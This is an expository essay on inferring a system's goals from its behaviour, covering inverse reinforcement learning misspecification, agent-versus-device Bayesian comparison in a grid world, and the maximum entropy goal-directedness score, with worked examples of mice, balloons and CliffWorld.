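Every error model is an assumption, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which false assumptions still lead to a usable reward function, given unlimited data. An observer who assumes perfect play needs that assumption to be exactly right. But the Boltzmann model can be wrong and still lead to a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions, as long as the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse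 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many reasonable algorithms should work even if the system never takes some actions.

The observer can rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best one, only if the system really is Boltzmann-rational, though the observer may be wrong about β. Such systems may be uncommon, since Skalse and Abate cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

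The wasp example fails even the weaker condition, because in the observer's model the best action is to stay away from the trap. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that none of the standard models guarantees that the observer will identify the best actions correctly if the observer is wrong about how the system's actions affect the world or how steeply the system discounts delay.

Suppose a mouse can reach bread in one move or cheese in five, and takes the bread. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the cheese is worth at most 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5, times as much as the bread. If the mouse's real discount factor is 0.5, the cheese could be worth up to 16 times as much. The observer could then be wrong about what the mouse would do if both were one move away.

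Rogers would include the discount in the goal, whereas *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines impatience as a fault separate from a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs. The distinction is useful because an observer can correct each fault differently. An experimenter can reveal impatience by varying the delay, and ignorance by showing the animal where the food is.

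Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that a very wide class of models of behaviour, including all the standard ones, is not robust to any amount of error in the discount or the model of the world. The two had expected that getting either almost right would give almost correct results. The finding allows for every possible reward function, so an observer with fewer candidates may do better. If only one transition can earn a reward, for example, an error about the discount no longer matters.

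### Systems without a separate goal

All these models separate the goal from the rest of the system. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. The system has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The engine consists of a world model, reasoning and other abilities. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that become active in particular situations, which makes it hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

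Carlsmith thinks that people fall somewhere between reasoning explicitly towards goals and relying on heuristics. They can often do a decent job of a new task at the first attempt, which suggests a general ability to reason towards goals. But they also find themselves taking a biscuit as they walk past the jar. Varied surroundings favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but could lose that advantage if both start to trade cryptocurrency.

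He also describes two people who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred simply loves the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Bob will probably do the job worse, because pity and disgust distract him. He is doing his best, but one of his own values holds him back, so an observer who had measured his ability elsewhere might wrongly think that he wasn't trying. This is a serious problem for any method that estimates a system's limits once and then applies them to every candidate goal.

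*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) goes further and doubts that intelligent systems have fixed goals at all. Its author, who writes as DragonGod, defines a strongly coherent system as one that approximately maximises the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that people and other animals aren't like this, and that their values are better described as context-dependent influences on decisions. Evolution favoured fear, play and friendship because they helped animals to reproduce, but animals value them for their own sake.

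That history shows that animals don't have evolution's "goal", but they could still have goals of their own, since one utility function could include both play and friendship. The dependence on context is a stronger point. An observer could add context to the utility function, so that biscuits are worth more within sight of the jar, but with enough such additions it would become a list of what the person does. DragonGod calls the whole argument low-confidence speculation.

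Experiments with language models have made the dispute more concrete. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models released in 2025 the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each, and split their errors into *bias*, the error in a model's average answer, and *variance*, the scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

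Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are unlikely to come from pursuing a stable goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that their measure has little to do with whether a system pursues a stable goal. By that measure, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is highly incoherent although it almost never fails, and a rock is perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for how consistent errors are across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments.

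The objection is right, because a system that pursues a goal but slips at random would make scattered errors. If a system has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can't recover, it gets through 10 steps without a slip 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Hägele and colleagues themselves make a similar point, that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it. In one experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

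### Mistakes as evidence of a goal

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) treats error as part of what makes behaviour goal-directed. An action that serves a goal can be correct or mistaken, too early or too late, too weak or too strong. The paper avoids defining goal-directedness by beliefs or desires so that its account also covers processes such as blood clotting.

The goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss, but nothing in the blood detects the injury itself. Platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, a physical sign of the thing that requires action. Similarly, a full stomach ends a meal hours before the nutrients reach the tissues. An animal that waited for the nutrients would eat far too much.

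Markers explain mistakes that occur reliably. The sequence that triggers clotting can also appear on a fatty deposit in an artery, and the clot then blocks the artery. A Venus flytrap smells of food, so flies land on it. Toads approach rectangles that move lengthwise, even when the rectangles aren't worms. Neither of the simple error models describes these mistakes well, because the mistakes aren't random and needn't become rarer as they become more harmful. Rogers's ascribed model does better, because a fly that can't tell a flytrap from food is in the same position as the animal with the berries.

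An old objection to accounts of this kind concerns autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directedness implies that the goal of this behaviour is self-destruction. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infections. The immune system attacks some of the body's cells because they carry markers that it can't distinguish from those of an infection. This is also the best answer to the claim that the wasp wants to end up in the trap.

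However, the answer depends on knowing the goal. An observer who has only the toad's behaviour could equally propose that its goal is to approach rectangles that move lengthwise, and would then count no mistakes. Hill and colleagues rule this out by asking which responses help the toad survive, which depends on its biology as well as its behaviour.

Learning can provide behavioural evidence of a system's goal. The worm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria and finds them by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that used to approach the smell avoid it after experience with these bacteria. If the smell itself had been the goal, they would have had no reason to stop approaching it.

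### The case for idealisation

Despite these objections, the idealised agent is still useful as a standard of comparison. An observer can't call an action a mistake without some idea of the correct action, and the idealised agent provides one for any candidate goal. The observer can then learn something specific about the system from each departure, such as that the system can't tell two berries apart or looks only two moves ahead.

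The standard is useful if it predicts behaviour well. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes an agent as goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. The worms meet this test, because an observer who assumes that their goal is to feed without harm can predict that they will change their response to a smell. So do people who take on an unfamiliar task, since an observer could not predict what they will do from their old habits alone.

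A bond trader who moves to cryptocurrency may keep following the old rules after they begin to lose money. An observer who assumes that the trader wants to make money and can learn reasonably well would expect the trader to drop them. In that case, a list of the rules predicts the trades better than the goal does. The observer can keep attributing the goal by assuming a limit on the trader's reasoning, and perhaps another for the next market, but a correction that covers only one market is no better than adding a line to the list.

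Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's answer to Nozick applies here too, because the model's accuracy in predicting the trader's next hundred trades is an objective fact.

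## Comparing an agent description with a device description

An observer can often predict a system's behaviour either from a list of rules, which describes it as a device, or from a goal, which describes it as an agent. To compare the two, Orseau and colleagues calculated how probable each class of description makes the observed behaviour, then converted the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

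### The two classes

A *device* description maps the system's past inputs and actions directly to a probability for each possible next action. An *agent* description specifies a utility function, and the observer has to work out which actions would serve it best. "If there is a wall in front, turn right" describes a device, and "get to the red balloon" describes an agent. Orseau and colleagues meant devices to stand for Dennett's physical stance, although a rule about turning at walls seems closer to his design stance.

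The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent to try, so the method averages over each class. Every device d has a weight w_d, every utility function u has a weight w_u, and the weights in each class add up to 1. The probability of the recorded actions, given the inputs, is then

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, d) for devices, and

M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, u) for agents.

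This kind of weighted average is called a *mixture*. It predicts almost as well as its best member. If the right description has weight w, the mixture gives the record at least w times the probability that the right description gives it. With four equally weighted goals, not knowing the right one in advance lowers the probability of the record by at most a factor of four.

Orseau and colleagues turn a utility function into action probabilities by assuming that the agent slips at random with probability ε, then averaging over all values of ε. For a given ε, if m of the A possible actions tie for best, the agent takes each of those with probability (1 − ε)/m and each of the others with probability ε/(A − m). For example, when a balloon lies up and to the right across an open floor, moving up and moving right may be equally good, and each then has probability (1 − ε)/2.

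Both classes start with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

### Five paths through a grid

The test used a grid with walls and four fixed balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters chose its path. The agent class contained four goals, one for each balloon, and the agent was assumed to know the whole grid.

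The devices reacted only to their last action and the kind of cell in front of them, meaning the next cell in the direction of that action. The cell could be empty, a wall or one of the four balloons, and there were four possible actions, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A device could respond to each context with any fixed set of probabilities, and the mixture gave all these sets equal weight. The mixture therefore predicts the system's next action from what it did earlier in the same context. When a context first comes up, each action has a probability of 1/4. If the system took the same action on all n earlier visits to that context, that action now has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4).

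Suppose that the triangle circles through four empty cells for 24 steps, so that it meets four contexts six times each. The probability of its six identical responses in one context is

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84.

For all four contexts, the probability is 1/84⁴, or about one in 50 million. Guessing each move at random would give the path a much lower probability of 1/4²⁴, or about one in 280 trillion.

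Orseau and colleagues report such probabilities as *negative log-likelihoods*, −ln P, so a lower number means a better prediction. The circling path in this example scores 17.7, and random guessing scores 33.3. Their own results were as follows:

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
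| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

To turn the second row into a probability, the observer first undoes the logarithms. The device class gives the path a probability of e^(−18.16), or about 0.000000013, and the agent class gives it e^(−11.31), or about 0.0000122. The path is therefore e^(18.16 − 11.31) = e^(6.85), or about 944, times as probable under the agent class. With equal starting odds, the probability of an agent is 944/945, or 0.999. The starting odds matter less as the evidence builds up. An observer who had given agents only a 1% chance at the start would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by 944 and arrive at a probability of 0.905.

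The detour to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the straight path, although the triangle wasted 30 of its 66 moves. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the inefficient route. Counting the moves supports this explanation. A step away from the balloon wastes two moves, because another step has to undo it, while a bump into a wall wastes one. So between 36 and 51 of the moves brought the triangle closer, and a reactive device would have had trouble producing that many.

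The wall-following result shows only that the four balloons, as goals, explain the triangle's path badly, with a score of 45.55. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls, but that a simple rule for turning at walls removes the appearance of agency. They didn't test that goal, because their agent class contained only the four balloons. It would probably have done badly too, since avoiding walls allows a move in any direction in open space and so can't explain why the triangle keeps going straight.

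### Changing goals on the way

People often change goals partway through. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues tested one more path, in which the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Lower scores mean higher probability. An agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14 on this path and the device class scores 64.49, so the device is about a trillion times more probable. An agent that can switch goals scores 30.30, which makes it about 700 trillion times more probable than the device.

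Both comparisons use the same path and the same device class, so the verdict depends only on what the observer allows an agent to do.

An agent that could switch goals freely would explain almost any path, because there is usually a balloon in the direction of the next move. The method therefore penalises switching. After step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a goal at random from the four. Keeping the same goal throughout a path of T steps has a probability of about 1/(T + 1), which adds only 3.9 to the score over 50 steps. Switching to a particular goal after step 25 has a probability of 1/26 × 1/4 = 1/104, which adds 4.6. Guessing one move at random adds ln 4, or about 1.4, so assuming a switch lowers the score only if the new goal predicts at least four moves. An agent that switched at every step would score worse than random guessing.

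The calculation also shows how the observer's opinion changes along the path. Early on, the triangle seems to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one. This becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor, but the other three goals still can't be told apart. After the triangle turns back, its destination is uncertain again until it passes the entrance to the middle corridor, when green becomes clearly the most likely goal.

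### A random walker

The method gives the triangle that moved at random a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither class predicted its moves well. Guessing each of its 100 moves at random would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than both the device's 141.64 and the agent's 144.11. But the formula divides all the probability between the two classes, so the one with the better score gets the higher probability even when both predict poorly.

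Suppose the observer adds a third class, "moves at random", and gives each class a starting probability of one third. The new class ends up with a probability of 0.95, the device class with 0.05 and the agent class with 0.004.

The random walker technically counts as a device, because a device may respond with any probabilities, including equal ones. The mixture scores worse than random guessing because it also gives weight to all the devices that respond more predictably. The agent class can also fit a random walker, but less well. An agent chooses evenly among the four directions at ε = 0.75 when one move is best, but at ε = 0.5 when two moves are best. No single value works in both situations, and the best fit was about 0.6. The odds of 12 to 1 therefore reflect details of the two models and don't show that the triangle was following a rule. An observer should check how well the winning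 class predicts before drawing conclusions from its win.

Random behaviour doesn't rule out a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) discusses the absent-minded driver, a standard case in decision theory. In one version, the driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed one. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off misses both. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit takes the right one a quarter of the time, which is the best possible without memory.

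Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use random behaviour as the alternative to agency. They take the probability of getting a given policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and divide this by the probability of picking the same policy at random from all possible policies. The ratio is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies generated each way. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, if p is 0.9, the ratio is 9.

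Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. Using random policies avoids having to list devices, but it makes it easier for a system to count as goal-directed. A simple rule such as following walls is no more likely to be drawn at random than any other policy, so the comparison ignores its simplicity. The rule may look goal-directed if it happens to produce movement like that of optimal policies. Xu and Rivera call their random policies a rough approximation to the device class and consider the original definition more elegant.

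### Rewriting agents as devices

The grid experiments used small, hand-chosen classes. For a general method, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer could run and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), as AIXI does. Utility functions can have weights of the same kind.

These weights create a problem, because any agent can be rewritten as a device. A program can contain a planner, which works out the best actions for a goal, followed by the goal itself. If the planner takes c bits, the device version of every agent is only c bits longer than its goal, so

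M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g.

The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. If the programming language has a built-in planner that takes only 3 bits to call, the limit is 8 to 1 and the probability of an agent can't rise above 0.89. If the planner takes 100 bits, the limit is about 10³⁰ to 1, which would hardly matter for a short record. But it would matter for a long enough record, and it depends on the language, not on how clearly the system pursues its goal.

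For devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest the *speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner loses much of its weight. This can create the opposite problem, because the agent class is not penalised for the time it spends planning. If every device can be rewritten as an agent, perhaps one whose goal is to do exactly what the device does, everything may look like an agent.

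To compensate, they suggest giving a utility function of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ), so a 10-bit function has a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They offer this only as an example and give no reason for doubling the length rather than tripling it, for instance.

McGregor and colleagues prove that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of weights. In their framework, an observer attributes to the system a belief about its environment and a success signal that the system may not be able to see. The system's goal is to succeed at least once. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can invent an environment in which the first departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. As with Shah's utility function, the behaviour is then the only optimal one, so even the triangle that follows walls is a perfect agent for some combination of goal and beliefs.

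McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for anyone who wants to use Bayesian methods to detect agents from behaviour. It rules out identifying agents by a kind of behaviour that only they can produce. It doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues, who accept that every physical system can be described either way and ask which description is better. But it means that the observer's answer to that question has to come from the restrictions on the classes and from the weights. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework doesn't determine which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's reasoning.

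They also treat the two descriptions as explanations of the same system, not as rival hypotheses about what kind of system it is. The phrase "the probability that the system is an agent" is therefore misleading. AlphaGo's policy network is a list of weights and also plays to win, so a probability of 0.999 for the agent description wouldn't make the list of weights any less accurate. The number is better understood as a measure of how much more successfully one class of descriptions predicts the recorded behaviour, taking into account the observer's prior probabilities.

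Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that change as a rational agent's would, and its actions as serving a goal. Their test doesn't compare how well the agent and device descriptions predict behaviour. It can't be applied from behaviour alone, because it starts from the internal states.

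### Dependence on the observer

Orseau and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", intended the probability to reflect differences in what observers know and how efficiently they can use each kind of description. They suggest choosing weights to match a particular observer's knowledge and computing power, and think comparing the method's results with people's own judgements would be informative.

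This is a good defence against the complaint that two observers may disagree. As with the thermostat, attributing a goal may be useful to one observer and not the other. Abel and colleagues likewise treat a preference for simple explanations as one of the commitments in an observer's frame. The approach is also more open than one that hides such choices, since anyone can inspect the classes and weights and recalculate the result.

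The defence works less well when observers need to agree, for example on whether an AI system is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. If two observers differ only in their starting odds, more evidence will bring them closer together, as long as neither begins with certainty. More evidence may not help if only one of them allows agents to switch goals, or if one has left the true goal off the list of possible goals. They can still compare how well their descriptions predict the system's next moves, which gives them a reason to revise a class of descriptions that predicts badly.

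However, Rohin Shah objected in the discussion of *grokking the intentional stance* that a goal may reliably predict an AI system's behaviour in every observed situation without giving reason to expect the same in a very different one. The essay's author replied that an observer could require the description to work in new situations too, but agreed that expecting it to do so takes further assumptions about how the system works. In the case of the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, odds of 940 to 1 favour the goal as an explanation of that path, but nobody moved the balloon to see whether the triangle would follow.

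## Measuring how well a goal predicts the actions

Comparing agents with devices requires an observer to choose a class of devices, and that choice can change the verdict. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by treating all available actions as equally likely. They based MEG on Dennett's view that an observer may attribute a goal to the extent that doing so helps to predict behaviour.

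### Scoring a single mouse

The mouse in the short corridor goes to the cheese four times in five. The observer first chooses a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

This isn't enough to predict the mouse's moves, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. The observer therefore considers every expected utility a policy could reach, from −1 to 1, and finds the most random policy at each level. Randomness here means the *entropy* of the policy's choices, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the action taken.

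Many policies have an expected utility of 0.6. Under one of them, the mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right and finds it six times in ten when it is on the left. This policy's entropy is 0 in the first situation and 0.67 in the second, or 0.34 on average. If the mouse instead finds the cheese eight times in ten on either side, the expected utility is the same and the entropy is 0.50, the highest of any policy with that expected utility. The first policy includes a preference for the right that the goal doesn't imply. By choosing the most random of these policies, the observer assumes only the mouse's goal and its level of success.

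The observer then picks the level that best predicts what the mouse does. If the observer predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability q, the average log-probability of its moves is 0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q).

| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Expected utility at that level | Average log-probability of the mouse's moves | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
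| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

The last column subtracts the score of an even guess, ln(1/2) = −0.69. The best row gives −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The bottom row shows why the observer can't just assume perfect play, since a single miss would refute that prediction. For a mouse that never misses, perfect play is the best prediction, and the MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

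In general, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A) ) ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, A is the number of actions available at each, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. For a single decision, π_β is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which guesses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect play as β grows. The value that fits this mouse is β = ln 2, because e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) is then 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

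### The score as evidence

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a policy directed at the goal over a random one. If the mouse finds the cheese in eight runs out of ten, that record is e^(10 × 0.193), or about seven, times as probable under the best-fitting prediction as under random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' method made the same record only about twice as probable, because it averages over all levels of skill. MEG uses the skill level that fits best, which the observer finds only after seeing the behaviour.

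An observer who has a record of runs but not the policy itself can estimate the score by averaging over the recorded runs instead of over the policy. MacDermott and colleagues propose this and call the estimate unbiased. It approaches the true score as the record grows, but it is too high on average for short records, because the observer can choose the skill level that best fits the chance variation in the data. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0. Over ten runs, it will usually find the cheese a little more or less than half the time, and its estimated score will average about 0.05. A quarter of the 0.19 could therefore come from luck alone in a record that short. Over 100 runs, the average falls to about 0.005.

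### A mouse that avoids cheese

A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. Its expected utility is −0.6, and the most random policy with that expected utility goes to the cheese with probability 0.2, which corresponds to β = −ln 2. That policy predicts this mouse's moves as well as the policy with β = ln 2 predicted the cheese-seeking mouse's moves.

The result makes sense because missing the cheese that reliably is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that, to distinguish the two, an observer could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, so the avoiding mouse would score −0.19. They leave the sign out for simplicity. Without it, an observer can't tell from the score whether to offer the mouse cheese or take it away. The observer can tell from the sign of β, unless the mouse is a contrarian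 like Armstrong and Mindermann's, which wants cheese but always picks the worse move.

The five mice from the beginning score as follows on two candidate goals:

| Policy | Score for getting the cheese | Score for reaching the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese four times in five | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
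| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

A score of zero for one goal doesn't mean that a mouse behaves randomly, as the mouse that always turns right shows.

### Scale, bounds and influence

Rescaling a utility function leaves the goal the same, so it shouldn't change the score. MEG's score stays the same because the most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 on the old scale is also the most random policy with 1.2 on the doubled scale. Only β changes, from ln 2 to half of that. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with the common shortcut of fixing β at 1. With β fixed, the average log-probability for a perfect mouse is −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to multiplying by −1, which turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese",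 so a policy always has the same unsigned score for a goal and its opposite.

The score can't be negative, because the observer can always choose β = 0, which makes the prediction a uniform guess. A log-probability is never above 0, so the most the observer can gain over uniform guessing from one decision with A available actions is ln A, which is 0.69 for two actions and 1.39 for four. The limit for a whole task is the sum of these limits over its decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. For example, a score of 5 would be unremarkable for a mouse that moves a hundred times, though a mouse that moves only once couldn't reach it.

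A system reaches the upper limit if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. It scores less if several actions tie for best. Suppose a mouse on an open floor can go up, down, left or right, and the cheese lies up and to the right, so up and right are equally good first moves. A mouse that always goes up first acts optimally, but the goal predicts that move with a probability of only 1/2. The mouse scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 out of a possible 1.39. Under a constant utility function, all actions tie and every policy is optimal, so this goal fits any behaviour, but its MEG is always 0.

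The same argument shows that a system can't score above 0 for a goal it has no influence over. If nothing the system does affects the outcome, all its policies have the same expected utility. The observer can then predict only with the most random policy at that one level, which is uniform guessing. For example, a mouse that always turns right when it rains in Paris still scores 0 for the goal of making it rain there.

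### Intermediate goals

Systems often pursue one thing as a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores at least as high for the means as for the end if the means screens off the end, meaning that someone who knows the state of the means learns nothing more about the end from what the system did.

Suppose a mouse can leave a lever up or down in the evening, and its chance of finding food in the morning depends only on the lever's position. The chance is 0.9 if the lever is down and 0.1 if it is up. Food is worth 1 to the mouse. The observer can construct a goal about the lever by giving each position the average utility that follows from it, 0.9 for down and 0.1 for up. Every policy has the same expected utility under the lever goal as under the food goal, so the two goals lead to the same predictions and the same score. Another goal about the lever may predict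 the mouse better, so the best lever goal scores at least as well as the food goal.

An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until morning. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that any agent with a goal for next week will already appear to have one for tomorrow. But a high score for the lever doesn't show that the mouse cares about levers for their own sake.

The condition often fails. The mouse in the corridor gets the cheese through its position, but it scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for reaching the right-hand end. Its position doesn't screen off the cheese, because being on the right gets it the cheese on some runs but not on others. A mouse that wants the cheese will go to different places on different runs, which no fixed preference for a place predicts. If the observer includes the cheese's location as well as the mouse's position, the condition holds and the score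 returns to 0.69.

### Computing the score over many steps

With many decisions in a row, the observer can't check every level of success by hand. MacDermott and colleagues adapt a method that the computer scientist Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning. It works backwards from the last step, as the calculation for an idealised agent does, but replaces the value of the best next action with a softer quantity:

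Q(s, a) = E[ r + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s′, a′)) ],

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Suppose that two actions there are worth 0.9 and 0.729. With β = 100, the second term comes to 0.900, which is practically the value of the better action. With β = 10 it comes to 0.917, slightly more than either. The softer quantity is the average value of the imperfect choices that the system will go on to make, plus a bonus for how random they are. Choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q) then gives the most random policy at the corresponding level of success, and for every level in a Markov decision process there is only one such policy.

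The observer must still find the β that fits. The slope of the predictive score with respect to β is the system's actual expected utility minus the expected utility of the model policy. The observer therefore raises β if the system does better than the model and lowers it if the system does worse. For the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five, the model policy at β = 0 has an expected utility of 0 and the mouse has 0.6. Raising β by that difference raises the model policy's expected utility to 0.54, and the next adjustment raises it to 0.58. β converges to ln 2, where both have an expected utility of 0.6. The score has only one peak, so the process can't get stuck on a lower one. With a perfect mouse, β keeps rising without limit, but the score approaches 0.69.

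Often the observer doesn't know which goal to propose. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content and may be trying to influence what its users like, but in an unknown direction. The observer can instead specify just the variables that the goal might concern and take the highest score that any utility function over them achieves. For a mouse and its cheese, this means trying only three utility functions. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

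### The walk beside the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both methods in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, there is a 0.3 probability that wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it. The reward is +10 for reaching the top right corner, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

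In the first experiment, agents followed an optimal policy except that they took a random action with probability ε. The scores fell as the agents became more random:

| Chance of a random action | Score for the environment's own reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The right-hand column shows that the method doesn't find goals in every agent. Although the neural network could express a wide range of utility functions over the squares, no goal it found predicted the nearly random agents' actions much better than chance.

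The middle column is more surprising. An agent that played perfectly for the same reward scored 37.8, so acting at random one time in ten cut the score by more than nine-tenths. This is probably because of the error model. A Boltzmann-rational system seldom makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but these agents acted at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. To account for the random moves there, the observer has to assume a low β, which predicts the other moves poorly. If this is right, a low score can mean that the system makes a different kind of mistake from the kind MEG's error model covers.

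In the second experiment, all the agents played perfectly, but the goal region was between one and four squares long.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The drop from one square to three supports this, although the score rises slightly at four. In the first row, the best goal found scores lower than the true reward, so the search missed a better goal.

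The score for the best goal found stays high throughout because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region. A goal that rewards only the nearest squares predicts the agent's path better than the reward it was built to maximise. With a region of four squares, the narrower goal has nearly twice the score of the true one. MEG is working as intended, since the narrower goal is the better predictor in that grid. But an observer who took the highest score to reveal the agent's goal would be wrong, and would expect the agent to stop heading for the region if somebody walled off the nearest squares.

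### Conditions on using the score

MacDermott and colleagues name several limits of their method. Recordings of a system aren't enough, because the observer also needs to know what expected utilities other policies would reach. That requires running those policies in the same environment or having an accurate model of it, which is easy in a grid but often impossible in a hospital or a market. The computation may also become intractable in large environments, and their experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

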